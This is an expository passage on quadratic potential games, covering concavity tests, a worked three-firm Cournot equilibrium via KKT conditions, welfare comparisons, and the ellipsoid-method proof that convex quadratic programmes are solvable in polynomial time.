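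The usual numerical test computes the eigenvalues of the matrix and checks whether the smallest is at least zero. Rounding makes this unreliable when the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero, as in the garden game, where the eigenvalues are 0 and 2. The computed value may be a tiny negative number, so the test cannot distinguish a concave potential from one that is very slightly not concave.

Elimination in rational arithmetic gives an exact answer. Look at the first diagonal entry:

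- If it is negative, the matrix is not positive semidefinite.
- If it is zero, the rest of its row must also be zero. Otherwise the matrix is not positive semidefinite. If the row is all zeros, delete it and the matching column.
- If it is positive, subtract multiples of the first row from the others to clear the first column, then delete the first row and column.

Repeat this on the smaller matrix until a check fails or nothing is left. For three firms with 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, the successive diagonal entries are 2, 3/2 and 4/3, so the matrix passes. The steps also express xᵀQx as a sum of squares:

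xᵀQx = 2(x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/2)² + (3/2)(x₂ + x₃/3)² + (4/3)x₃².

Anyone can check that the function is never negative by expanding the right-hand side. The procedure takes polynomial time if the fractions are handled carefully.

The potential can fail to be concave even when each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, as the game in which both players receive xy showed. Concavity in a player's own strategy depends only on the diagonal blocks Q_ii, while concavity of the potential also depends on the interactions. Suppose n players have scalar strategies, with Q_ii = 1 and Q_ij = c for every pair. Each payoff is then concave in the player's own strategy for any c. But the eigenvalues of Q are 1 − c and 1 + (n − 1)c, so the potential is concave only if c lies between −1/(n − 1) and 1. A negative c means that the players' efforts reinforce one another, and the lower bound on c moves closer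 to 0 as the number of players grows. With 11 players, it is −0.1.

The weighted-potential test is therefore a poor guide to how hard a game is to solve. Minarchenko (2018), in *Search of Nash equilibrium in quadratic nonconvex game with weighted potential*, looks for conditions under which a quadratic game has a weighted potential. This potential is generally not concave, and finding its global maximum requires mixed-integer programming.

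### Equality constraints

If equality constraints limit the players' strategies, only directions that stay inside the feasible set matter. Suppose a player divides a budget of 1 between two projects, and Q has 1s on the diagonal and −2s off it. This matrix is not positive semidefinite, since xᵀQx = −2 at x = (1, 1). But the player can only move money from one project to the other, in the direction (1, −1), which gives 6, so the potential is concave on the feasible set.

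The simplest way to handle this is to use the equalities to eliminate variables and then apply both tests to what remains. In matrix terms, this means testing ZᵀQZ instead of Q, where the columns of Z span the directions that satisfy the equalities. Ordinary bounds such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 6 do not affect the result, because a quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere. Inequalities matter only when they combine to force an equality, as x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1 do.

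With equality constraints, a game can also have a potential when Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ᵀ differ. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and the other player 0. If we write each mixed strategy as two probabilities, Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ᵀ differ. But the two probabilities add up to 1, so we can describe the players by their probabilities of defecting, p and q. Their payoffs are then 3 + 2p − 3q − pq and 3 + 2q − 3p − pq. Both mixed derivatives are −1, so the game has a potential, 2p + 2q − pq.

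This potential is not concave, because its matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Nor is the potential of any other finite game with mixed strategies, unless the interactions vanish in the feasible directions. A player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks are zero. If a semidefinite matrix has a zero on the diagonal, every entry in that row is zero.

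### Payoffs of higher degree

When payoffs are polynomials of degree 3 or more, the curvature of the potential changes from point to point, so the matrix of second derivatives must pass the test everywhere in the strategy set. In *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) prove that deciding whether a game is concave (each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy) or monotone is strongly NP-hard once some player's payoff has degree at least 3 in that player's own strategy. "Strongly" means that the problem remains hard even if all the coefficients are small whole numbers. Their proof builds on earlier results about deciding whether a single polynomial is convex. A single polynomial is the potential of a one-player game, so deciding whether a potential is concave is hard too.

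This is a worst-case result, and many games have enough structure to avoid it. Minarchenko (2014), in *Use of branch and bound method for search of an equilibrium*, studies competing firms whose potential is a cubic polynomial and generally not concave. Suppose two firms sell at a price of 14 minus total output, and each has costs x³/3 − 2x² + 5x, so that marginal cost first falls and then rises. The matrix to test has diagonal entries 2x₁ − 2 and 2x₂ − 2, with 1s off the diagonal. The diagonal entries are smallest when outputs are smallest, so one test at the lowest permitted outputs is enough. The potential is concave if both firms must produce at least 1.5 units, but not if they are allowed to produce nothing.

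For games without such structure, Leon and colleagues offer a sequence of increasingly strong sufficient tests. A game with an exact potential is monotone if and only if the potential is concave, so their tests for monotonicity apply directly. Let H(x) be the matrix of second derivatives of Φ. The potential is concave exactly when yᵀH(x)y ≤ 0 for every feasible x and every y of length 1. Each test computes the smallest number λ for which it can prove that λ − yᵀH(x)y is never negative. It proves this by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares plus terms that are non-negative under the constraints on x and y. Later tests allow polynomials of higher degree in the proof. Each test is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem in which a matrix of unknowns must be positive semidefinite.

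If any level returns λ ≤ 0, the potential is concave. Under a mild technical condition on the strategy sets, the values of λ never increase from one level to the next and converge to the true maximum of yᵀH(x)y. If that maximum is negative, λ therefore becomes negative at some finite level. If it is exactly zero, λ may approach zero without reaching it. Leon and colleagues show that games where the maximum is zero have measure zero among monotone games of a given degree, so a monotone game with randomly chosen coefficients would almost surely receive a certificate. But the games people write down are not random, and flat directions like the one in the garden game are common in practice.

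Proving that the potential is not concave requires a feasible point where H(x) has a positive eigenvalue. A positive λ is not enough, since a higher level might still prove concavity.

There is no useful general bound on the level a game will need, and the programmes grow quickly. On a laptop, Leon and colleagues certified a two-player game of degree 4 in about 0.05 seconds. For a degree-8 game with four free variables, finding the nearest game that passes the test at a given level took about 37 seconds. They cite a rule of thumb that problems of degree 4 or 6 are limited to about a dozen variables.

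The nearest game that passes the test can differ a lot from the original. In one of the paper's examples, deleting the term 10x₁x₂ would be enough to make a zero-sum game pass, but the programme returned a game in which every coefficient had changed by 10. Both games count as equally near because distance is defined as the largest change in any one coefficient.

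## Writing the quadratic programme and reading off the equilibrium

Three firms sell the same good at a price of 10 − s, where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is their total output. Each unit costs firm 1 one to make, firm 2 two and firm 3 six. Firm 1's plant can make at most 3 units, and the other two firms have no limit. The profits are

u₁ = x₁(9 − s)

u₂ = x₂(8 − s)

u₃ = x₃(4 − s).

### The programme

Every firm's output lowers every other firm's return at the same rate, so the game has an exact potential. The matrix Q has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and b = (9, 8, 4). The programme is to maximise

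Φ = 9x₁ + 8x₂ + 4x₃ − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃

subject to x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ 3.

The eigenvalues of Q are 4, in the direction (1, 1, 1), and 1, in every direction that leaves total output unchanged, such as (1, −1, 0). Both are positive, so Φ is strictly concave and the game has exactly one equilibrium. The same is true for any number n of firms, since the eigenvalues are then n + 1 and 1. *Algorithms for finding global and local equilibrium points of Nash-Cournot equilibrium models* (2018) describes the equilibrium of the linear model as the unique solution of a strongly convex quadratic programme.

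Most solvers minimise ½xᵀPx + qᵀx, so P = Q and q = −b. The factor of ½ makes it easy to enter the wrong matrix. For example, the coefficient of x₁² in Φ is −1, but the first diagonal entry of P must be 2.

More complicated costs often fit the same format. If firm 2 also had a cost of kx₂²/2, the second diagonal entry would be 2 + k. A unit cost that rises in steps needs an extra variable. Suppose firm 2's first 2 units cost two each and any further units cost four each. We can write x₂ = y + z, with 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 and z ≥ 0, and charge two for each unit of y and four for each unit of z. At the optimum, z is positive only if y = 2, because y is cheaper. This does not work if the unit cost falls in steps, because the optimum would then include the cheaper units before the more expensive ones.

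### Solving the KKT conditions by hand

The slope of Φ in firm i's output is b_i − s − x_i. Let λ be the multiplier on firm 1's capacity and μ_i the multiplier on x_i ≥ 0. The KKT conditions are

9 − s − x₁ = λ − μ₁

8 − s − x₂ = −μ₂

4 − s − x₃ = −μ₃.

We guess which constraints bind (hold with equality), set the multipliers on the other constraints to zero, and solve for the outputs. A guess is right if the outputs satisfy all the constraints and no multiplier is negative.

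| Constraints guessed to bind | Resulting outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.75, 2.75, −1.25) | Firm 1 exceeds its capacity and firm 3's output is negative |
| x₃ = 0 | (10/3, 7/3, 0) | Firm 1 exceeds its capacity |
| x₁ = 3 | (3, 3, −1) | Firm 3's output is negative |
| x₁ = 3, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | (3, 0, 0) | μ₂ = −5 |
| x₁ = 3, x₃ = 0 | (3, 2.5, 0) | All conditions hold |

In the last row, s is 5.5 and the price is 4.5. The multipliers are λ = 0.5 and μ₃ = 1.5, and the other two are zero. Since Φ is concave, any point that satisfies the KKT conditions is a solution, so we do not need to try the remaining guesses.

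There are only 12 possible guesses here. With 100 firms that each either produce or don't, there are 2¹⁰⁰ guesses, so large programmes need the algorithms in the next two sections.

A single market can be solved more simply by searching for the total output s, because each firm's equilibrium output depends only on that total. For a given s, the KKT conditions require firm 1 to make 9 − s, firm 2 to make 8 − s and firm 3 to make 4 − s, adjusted where necessary to respect the constraints. If s = 5, these outputs are 3, 3 and 0, which add up to 6, so s is too low. If s = 6, they add up to 5, so s is too high. At s = 5.5 they add up to 5.5, which is the equilibrium total. *Network Cournot Competition* (Abolhassani, Bateni and colleagues, 2014) uses nested binary searches to solve single markets quickly, even when the price is a concave rather than linear function of total output.

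### What the multipliers measure

The slope of Φ with respect to firm i's output equals the slope of firm i's own profit. Each multiplier therefore measures one firm's incentive to violate one of its constraints.

- The capacity multiplier is 0.5. If firm 1 could make slightly more while the others kept their outputs fixed, its profit would rise by 0.5 per extra unit. It would earn a margin of 3.5 on the extra unit but lose 1 on each of the 3 units it already sells, because the price would fall.
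- The multiplier on x₃ ≥ 0 is 1.5. Firm 3 would lose 1.5 on its first unit, which costs six to make and sells for 4.5. Its unit cost would have to fall below 4.5 before it entered the market.
- The multiplier on x₂ ≥ 0 is zero because firm 2 is producing. Its marginal profit is also zero, so it has no reason to change its output in either direction.

In a game that needed weights, dividing a multiplier by the player's weight converts it to that player's own units.

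The capacity multiplier is the rate at which the maximum of Φ rises with firm 1's capacity. It does not measure how much firm 1 should pay for a larger plant, because firm 2 would respond to the expansion. If firm 1's capacity is c, with c close to 3, firm 2 makes (8 − c)/2 and firm 1's equilibrium profit is 5c − c²/2. At c = 3, this profit rises at a rate of 2 per unit of capacity, four times the multiplier. Firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit for every unit firm 1 adds, so the price falls by 0.5 instead of 1, and firm 1 loses 1.5 on its existing sales instead of 3.

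Without the capacity limit, the equilibrium is (10/3, 7/3, 0), the second row of the table, and the price is 13/3. The limit reduces firm 1's output by 1/3 and raises firm 2's by 1/6. Firm 1's profit falls from about 11.11 to 10.5, while firm 2's rises from about 5.44 to 6.25. Their joint profit rises slightly, although the maximum of Φ falls because the added constraint binds.

### Checking the answer

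The last step is to compute each firm's best response to the others' outputs. This uses only the original profits, so it can catch mistakes in the programme as well as in solving it.

- Firm 1 faces rivals who make 2.5 units, so its profit is x₁(6.5 − x₁). This peaks at 3.25, which is above its capacity, so its best response is 3.
- Firm 2 faces rivals who make 3 units, so its profit is x₂(5 − x₂), which peaks at 2.5.
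- Firm 3 faces rivals who make 5.5 units, so its profit is x₃(−1.5 − x₃). Its best response is to make nothing.

No firm can gain by changing its output, so (3, 2.5, 0) is an equilibrium.

Suppose the modeller had entered 1s on the diagonal of P instead of 2s. The solver would return (3, 5, 0) without warning, since the matrix of all 1s is also positive semidefinite. At that point the price is 2 and firm 2 earns nothing. It could earn 6.25 by cutting its output to 2.5, so the check would expose the error.

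### What the potential leaves out

The wrong matrix in fact solves a different economic problem. Define welfare as the most that buyers would be willing to pay for the goods, minus the cost of making them. Here it is bᵀx − s²/2, and its matrix consists entirely of 1s. The firms' joint profit is bᵀx − s². The potential is

Φ = bᵀx − s²/2 − (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)/2.

So Φ is welfare minus half the sum of the squared outputs. The slope of welfare in firm i's output is the price minus the unit cost, which would be the firm's marginal profit if it ignored its effect on the price. The extra term in Φ subtracts x_i from this slope to account for that effect, since each additional unit lowers the price of the x_i units the firm already sells.

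| Outputs | Price | Joint profit | Welfare | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 6 | 19 | 27 | 22 |
| (3, 2.5, 0) | 4.5 | 16.75 | 31.875 | 24.25 |
| (3, 5, 0) | 2 | 3 | 35 | 18 |

Each row of this table maximises a different function. A cartel would choose (3, 1, 0), but firm 2 could then increase its profit from 4 to 6.25 by raising its output to 2.5. A planner who cared about buyers and firms equally would choose (3, 5, 0).

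Since outputs are never negative, Φ lies between joint profit and welfare. For n identical firms producing equal amounts, Φ is 1/n times joint profit plus (n − 1)/n times welfare. With one firm it is the monopolist's profit, and with many firms it is close to welfare.

At the equilibrium in the example, welfare is about 91% of its maximum. The share can be much lower when high-cost firms take sales from a low-cost one. Suppose the price is 1 − s, one firm has no costs, and a very large number of others have a unit cost of 1/3. In equilibrium the price is just above 1/3, the low-cost firm makes about a third of a unit, and the others together make about the same amount. Welfare is about 1/3, compared with a maximum of 1/2. *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (2012) bounds the welfare loss for convex price curves. The bound depends on how steep the curve is at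 the equilibrium compared with its average slope between the equilibrium and the social optimum.

### Where the Cournot potential comes from and what it is used for

Antoine Augustin Cournot introduced the model of competing on quantity in 1838, using the example of two owners of springs selling water. Much later, Bergstrom and Varian gave one answer to what such firms jointly maximise in *Two Remarks on Cournot Equilibria*. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for firms that compete strategically to behave as if a single agent were maximising a "fictitious" function. Slade also showed that equilibria which do not maximise this function are generically unstable. The three-firm game has no such equilibria, because its potential is concave and so every equilibrium maximises it. Slade's working paper dates from 1989, seven years before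 Monderer and Shapley's paper, which used Cournot competition with a straight-line price as an example.

Abolhassani and colleagues extended the potential to firms that sell in several markets, where a firm's cost can depend on everything it makes. In one of their examples, firm A sells in markets 1 and 2 and firm B sells only in market 2. The price in each market is 1 minus twice the amount sold there, and each firm's cost is half the square of its total output. With the variables ordered as A's sales in market 1, A's sales in market 2 and B's sales in market 2, the rows of Q are (5, 1, 0), (1, 5, 2) and (0, 2, 5), and every entry of b is 1. The solution is (0.18, 0.1, 0.16), with prices of 0.64 in market 1 and 0.48 in market 2. If B could sell in both markets, both prices would be 0.5. Excluding B from market 1 therefore raises the price there and lowers it in market 2, because A shifts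 its sales towards market 1 and B sells more in market 2.

The main practical use is in energy economics, where modellers have usually written out every firm's KKT conditions and solved them together as a complementarity problem, in which each multiplier or its constraint's slack must be zero. *Solving oligopolistic equilibrium problems with convex optimization* (2020) shows that most of these models can instead be written as a single optimisation problem, with market-power terms added to the usual welfare objective. In the three-firm example, the market-power term is −(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)/2. Large instances took minutes instead of hours with standard software, and one ran 640 times faster. *Equilibria in Network Constrained Markets with System Operator* (2025) adds a system operator to a network of markets joined by links of limited capacity, and finds that the game still has a potential and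 an essentially unique equilibrium when the model's price and welfare functions are affine.

These results depend on the price being linear in total output s. If the price is a nonlinear function p(s), the mixed second derivative is p′(s) + x_i p″(s) for firm i's profit and p′(s) + x_j p″(s) for firm j's. When p″ is not zero, the two are equal only where the firms produce the same amount. For example, if the price is 10 − s² and two firms make 1 and 2 units, the derivatives are −8 and −10, so the game has no exact potential.

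An equilibrium can sometimes be computed efficiently even when the game has no potential. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi (2026), in *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition*, study firms that sell in several markets, where the price in each is a decreasing concave polynomial of the amount sold. Each firm has a limited capacity and a convex quadratic cost that can depend separately on its sales in each market. They show that an equilibrium can be approximated to high precision in polynomial time in three cases: when the polynomials have degree at most 3, when they have degree 4 and at most three firms sell in any one market, and when they have degree 5 and at most two firms do. Beyond these limits, even approximating an equilibrium roughly is PPAD-hard. But if each firm's cost is a convex polynomial of its total output alone, there is a polynomial-time algorithm for every degree.

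### Describing all the equilibria

The three-firm game has one equilibrium, but when a game has many, a solver returns just one of them. If it returns x*, all the others satisfy the equations derived earlier:

Qx = Qx* and bᵀx = bᵀx*.

Conversely, every feasible x that satisfies these equations is an equilibrium. If Qx = Qx*, then xᵀQx = xᵀQx* = x*ᵀQx*, so the quadratic part of Φ is the same at both points. The second equation makes the linear part the same too, so x also maximises Φ.

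Mangasarian (1988), in *A Simple Characterization of Solution Sets of Convex Programs*, proves that the gradient of the objective is the same at every solution of a convex programme. In a game with a concave potential, each player's marginal incentives are therefore the same at every equilibrium. Mangasarian also derives a polyhedral description of the solutions of a convex quadratic programme.

In the garden game, where two neighbours contribute x and y between 0 and 1, the potential is Φ = −½(x + y)² + (x + y). Every entry of Q is 1 and b = (1, 1). If the solver returns x* = (0.3, 0.7), then both entries of Qx* are 1 and so is bᵀx*, so all the equations reduce to x + y = 1.

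In this example the equation bᵀx = bᵀx* is redundant, but in general we can't omit it. For instance, if a single player maximises Φ = x over 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then Q is zero and every x satisfies Qx = Qx*, but only the maximiser, x = 1, satisfies bᵀx = bᵀx*.

### Choosing among the equilibria

Because the equilibria form a polyhedron, finding the best one by a linear criterion is a linear programme. To find the equilibrium in which the first neighbour contributes least, we minimise x subject to x + y = 1 and the bounds on x and y, which gives (0, 1). To make the larger contribution as small as possible, we add a variable t and the constraints x ≤ t and y ≤ t, then minimise t, which gives (1/2, 1/2). Minimising a convex quadratic criterion, such as the squared distance from the neighbours' contributions last year, requires a second convex quadratic programme.

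The total of the players' payoffs is often the most natural criterion, but maximising it can be much harder. The subset-sum problem, a standard NP-complete problem, asks whether some of a given list of positive whole numbers a₁, …, a_n add up to a target m. We can turn it into a question about equilibria. Let each of n players choose x_i between 0 and 1, and write S = a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n. Take the potential mS − S²/2, with m no larger than the sum of all the numbers, so that the equilibria are the points where S = m. Each player's payoff consists of the terms of the potential that involve x_i, minus a cost that some other player's choice imposes. Player i's choice imposes a cost of a_i²x_i/2 on one other player, which does not affect anybody's incentives. At an equilibrium, the payoffs add up to

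−½ Σ a_i²x_i(1 − x_i).

This total is never positive, and it is zero only if every x_i is 0 or 1 and the numbers with x_i = 1 add up to m. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and m = 8, the equilibrium (1, 1, 0) has a total of zero. With m = 7, every equilibrium has a negative total, because no selection of the numbers adds up to 7. A fast method for finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would therefore solve the subset-sum problem, even though finding some equilibrium is easy.

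## The first polynomial-time proof: Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan

In 1979 Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan announced a method that solves any convex quadratic programme with rational coefficients exactly in polynomial time, without guessing which constraints bind. They published the full paper, *The polynomial solvability of convex quadratic programming*, in 1980. Tseng (1988), in *A Simple Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Convex Quadratic Programming*, credits them with the first polynomial-time algorithm for the problem.

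### Before 1979

Exact algorithms for quadratic programmes already existed. Many adapted the simplex method, which solves linear programmes by moving between corners of the feasible set. The quadratic versions move from one guess about which constraints bind to the next. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Quadratic programming* notes that they finish after finitely many steps. But Ye and Tse, in *An Extension of Karmarkar's Projective Algorithm for Convex Quadratic Programming*, point out that the number of steps is exponential in the worst case.

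Linear programming, the special case in which Q is zero, was in the same position. The simplex method was fast in practice but exponential in the worst case, and nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm existed. Khachiyan (1979), in *A polynomial algorithm in linear programming*, showed that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. His note reached its journal in October 1978, and the full paper on quadratic programming reached another journal four months later, in February 1979.

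The ellipsoid method came from convex optimisation rather than linear programming. D. B. Yudin and A. S. Nemirovskii described it in 1976, and N. Z. Shor gave the first fully explicit version in 1977. Khachiyan then proved that a limited number of steps, each using a limited number of digits, is enough to decide whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. Bland, Goldfarb and Todd (1981) trace this history and explain Khachiyan's contribution in *The Ellipsoid Method*.

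### A solution with short numbers

An algorithm can't write down an exact answer in polynomial time unless some exact answer is short. To see that one is, assume that all the coefficients are whole numbers. (If they are fractions, we can multiply through by a common denominator.) Let Ax = d collect the constraints that bind at a solution. The KKT conditions then give the linear equations

Qx + Aᵀλ = b

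Ax = d.

If the programme has a solution, some subset of these equations determines a solution uniquely. By Cramer's rule, each unknown is then a ratio of two determinants with integer entries, with the same denominator D for every unknown. Ye and Tse bound the numerators and denominators by 2^L, so each takes at most about L bits.

In the three-firm example, firm 1 was at its capacity and firm 3 made nothing. The remaining equations are x₁ = 3, x₁ + 2x₂ = 8 and 2x₁ + x₂ + λ = 9. The determinant of their coefficients is 2 in absolute value, so every unknown must be a multiple of 1/2. The solution is x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2.5 and λ = 0.5.

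The maximum of Φ is short too. Multiplying the first equation by xᵀ and using the second gives xᵀQx = bᵀx − dᵀλ, so

Φ(x) = ½(bᵀx + dᵀλ).

The maximum is therefore a whole number divided by 2D. For the three firms it is 24.25, or 97/4.

The bound applies to at least one solution, but not to all. In the garden game, contributions of 1/√2 and 1 − 1/√2 form an equilibrium that fractions cannot express exactly. The equilibria (0, 1) and (1, 0) have short descriptions.

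### From a maximum to yes-or-no questions

Kozlov and colleagues first find the maximum value of Φ and then a point that attains it. They find the value by bisection, repeatedly testing whether some feasible x satisfies Φ(x) ≥ t. If we know that the maximum lies between 32 and 40, we test t = 36, and then 38 if such an x exists or 34 if not.

Each question is a convex feasibility problem, meaning a search for a point in a convex set. If Φ is at least t at two feasible points, it is also at least t at every point between them, because Φ is concave. Without concavity, the set could consist of separate pieces, and the method described next could discard the wrong one.

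### Cutting an ellipse in half

The ellipsoid method looks for a point in a set by enclosing the set in an ellipsoid, which generalizes an ellipse to any number of dimensions. At each step it tests the ellipsoid's centre, c. If c is in the set, the search is over. Otherwise the method cuts the ellipsoid in half through c, so that the whole set lies on one side, and continues with the smallest ellipsoid that contains that half.

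There are two kinds of cut. If c violates a linear constraint, the cut runs parallel to that constraint. If c satisfies all the linear constraints but Φ(c) < t, the cut uses the slope of Φ. Because Φ is concave, every point z with Φ(z) ≥ t satisfies

∇Φ(c)ᵀ(z − c) ≥ Φ(z) − Φ(c) > 0.

All such points therefore lie on the uphill side of the cut.

Suppose the current ellipse is the unit disc and the set lies in its right half. The new ellipse is centred at (1/3, 0), with semi-axes of 2/3 horizontally and 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 vertically. It contains the half-disc, touching its boundary at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its area is 2/3 × 2/√3 ≈ 0.77 times that of the disc. Every ellipse is a stretched disc, and stretching does not change ratios of areas, so each cut in two dimensions reduces the area by the same factor.

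We can use this method to test whether Φ can reach 38 in the original two-firm game, where outputs lie between 0 and 6 and Φ has its maximum of 39 at (5, 2). We start with the disc of radius 3√2 around (3, 3), which contains the whole square of possible outputs. At (3, 3), Φ is 36 and its gradient is (3, 0), so we keep the half of the disc where x₁ ≥ 3. The new centre is a third of a radius to the right, at about (4.41, 3). Φ is about 38.24 there, so one cut is enough to show that Φ can reach 38.

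In n dimensions, we can describe an ellipsoid by its centre c and a positive definite matrix B, as the set of points x with (x − c)ᵀB⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1. If the cut keeps the points with aᵀx ≤ aᵀc, the new centre and matrix are

c′ = c − (1/(n + 1)) · Ba/√(aᵀBa)

B′ = (n²/(n² − 1)) · (B − (2/(n + 1)) · Ba(Ba)ᵀ/(aᵀBa)).

Each cut multiplies the volume by less than e^(−1/(2(n+1))), a factor that approaches 1 as n grows. With 100 variables, a cut removes only about 0.5% of the volume, and it takes about 140 cuts to halve it. An older method, which A. Levin and D. J. Newman proposed independently in 1965, cuts a polyhedron through its centre of gravity and removes at least 37% of the volume in any dimension. But that centre is extremely hard to compute in many dimensions, whereas computing the next ellipsoid takes only a few matrix operations.

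### When to stop cutting

Suppose we ask whether Φ can reach 40 in the two-firm game. It can't, so no centre will pass the test, and we need a rule for when to stop. If we ask about t = 39 instead, the answer is yes, but Φ equals 39 only at (5, 2), and the centres may keep getting closer to that point without ever reaching it.

We can solve both problems by loosening every constraint by a tiny amount ε, including Φ(x) ≥ t. If some point meets the original constraints, every point in a small ball around it meets the loosened ones. So once the ellipsoid has less volume than the ball, we know that the original constraints have no solution.

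But ε must also be small enough that loosening the constraints does not turn a "no" into a "yes". Two different fractions with denominators q and r differ by at least 1/(qr), so the size bound guarantees that if the maximum of Φ is below t, it is below by at least some minimum amount. Loosening the linear constraints by ε raises the maximum by at most ε times the sum of the multipliers, each of which is at most 2^L. A small enough ε can therefore be written with polynomially many digits.

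Bland and colleagues give bounds for systems of linear inequalities. If a system has a solution, it has one in the ball of radius 2^L around the origin, where the search starts. Loosening each inequality by 2^(−L) does not make an unsolvable system solvable, and if the original system has a solution, the solution set of the loosened system contains a ball of radius 2^(−2L). After 6n(n + 1)L cuts, the ellipsoid is too small to contain that ball.

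A computer also has to round the numbers, because the formula for the new centre contains a square root. Khachiyan showed that 23L binary digits before the point and 38nL after it are enough, provided the algorithm slightly enlarges each ellipsoid so that rounding can't cut off a solution.

Ye and Tse credit Kozlov and colleagues with a bound of O(L²n⁴) arithmetic operations for the quadratic problem. This matches a rough count in which bisection takes about L steps, each step takes about n²L cuts, and each cut takes about n² operations. *Direct ellipsoid method for convex quadratic program* (1996) applies the ellipsoid method directly to the quadratic programme and reaches an approximate solution in O(n⁴L) operations.

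*Polynomially Bounded Algorithms for Some Classes of LCPs* presents another proof of the same result, by Chung and Murty, that does not search over t. They write the KKT conditions as a complementarity problem and use the ellipsoid method to find a point that almost satisfies them. From that point they work out which constraints bind.

### Rounding to the exact answer

Bisection only narrows down the maximum, but the size bound leaves few candidates for its exact value. In the version of the two-firm game where firm 2's unit cost is 4, D is at most 3 whichever constraints bind, so the maximum is a fraction with a denominator of at most 6. Two different fractions of this kind differ by at least 1/36, so once bisection shows that the maximum lies between 41.32 and 41.34, it must be 124/3.

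Listing the candidates would take too long when the denominators are large, so Kozlov and colleagues use continued fractions. For example, if the approximate value is 41.33, the part after the point is 0.33, and 1/0.33 is about 3.03. Dropping the 0.03 gives 41 + 1/3, which is 124/3. In general, Ye and Tse's bounds place the optimal value between −2^(2L) and 2^(3L), so about 5L halvings leave an interval short enough to round.

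Once they have the exact maximum, Kozlov and colleagues look for a point that attains it. They take the constraints one at a time and use the ellipsoid method to test whether Φ can still reach its maximum if that constraint holds with equality. If it can, they keep the equality for all later tests. With m constraints, this takes m tests instead of up to 2^m guesses. For the three firms, where the maximum is 24.25, the tests go as follows.

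| Equality tested | Equality already kept | Highest possible Φ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | None | 16 | Reject |
| x₂ = 0 | None | 18.25 | Reject |
| x₃ = 0 | None | 24.25 | Keep |
| x₁ = 3 | x₃ = 0 | 24.25 | Keep |

The last step maximises Φ subject to the kept equalities alone, which only requires solving linear equations. Here it gives x₂ = 2.5.

The point returned by this last step always satisfies the other inequalities, even though the step ignores them. Some feasible maximiser satisfies all the kept equalities. Suppose the step returned a point that violated one of the inequalities. Then Φ would be constant on the segment between the two points, and the segment would contain a feasible maximiser at which a rejected constraint holds with equality. This is a contradiction, because that constraint would have passed its test and been kept.

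The same procedure works when there are many equilibria, because Φ has only one maximum value even if several points attain it. In the garden game it returns (0, 1) or (1, 0), depending on the order of the tests. Rounding an approximate equilibrium directly is less safe. If three neighbours shared the garden, each might contribute 0.33 in an approximate solution, and rounding to the nearest whole number would reduce every contribution to zero.

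### Exact equilibria for any number of players

The theorem applies to games because the maximisers of a concave potential are exactly the equilibria. Suppose a quadratic game has rational coefficients, a concave potential and linear constraints on each player's strategy. If the game has an equilibrium, we can compute an exact rational one in polynomial time. The number of players affects the running time only by making the input longer.

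Testing whether a game has a potential and whether that potential is concave also takes polynomial time. In games that need weights, each player's weight is a product of ratios Q_ij/Q_ji along a chain of players, so the number of bits needed to write it is at most about the total for those coefficients.

We can also detect when the game has no equilibrium. Suppose the players' strategy sets are non-empty and Ax ≤ d now lists all their constraints. Then Φ has no maximum exactly when there is a direction v with Av ≤ 0, Qv = 0 and bᵀv > 0. We can move in such a direction forever without leaving the feasible set, and Φ rises at a constant rate. We can find v, if it exists, by solving a linear programme. In the earlier game with potential y − (x − y)²/2, where the players can choose any real numbers, v = (1, 1) works.

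### Why exactness needs quadratic payoffs and linear constraints

The ellipsoid method can approximately solve many other convex problems. The exact result depends on the KKT equations being linear, which requires a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

With a cubic objective, the solution may be irrational. For example, 6x − x³ is concave for x ≥ 0 and has its maximum there at x = √2. A quadratic constraint can have the same effect. Maximising x + y over the disc x² + y² ≤ 1 gives x = y = 1/√2.

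Even a whole-number solution can be too long to write down in polynomial time. Suppose we minimise x₃₁ subject to x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≥ x₁², x₃ ≥ x₂² and so on up to x₃₁ ≥ x₃₀². Every constraint describes a convex set, and the problem fits on a few lines. But the smallest possible x₃₁ is 2 raised to the power 2³⁰, which has more than a billion binary digits.

### Why people rarely run it

In November 1979 the *New York Times* reported Khachiyan's result with the word "Shazam!", and some newspapers later declared the travelling salesman problem solved. Bland and colleagues attribute the excitement to journalists who assumed that a polynomial-time algorithm must also be fast in practice.

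The bounds suggest that the ellipsoid method is slow in practice. For a system of linear inequalities with 100 variables and an input length of 10,000 bits, Khachiyan's analysis allows up to 606 million cuts, with 38 million binary digits after the point in every number. Ye and Tse observe that the method behaves much like its worst case, although worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, as they are for the simplex method. Bland and colleagues tried cuts that remove more than half of the ellipsoid, but convergence was still slow. They also note that the method can take little advantage of sparse data, even though most coefficients in large practical problems are zero. In ordinary computer arithmetic, rounding errors in the simple formulas almost always make the matrix B indefinite, so the next step may require the square root of a negative number.

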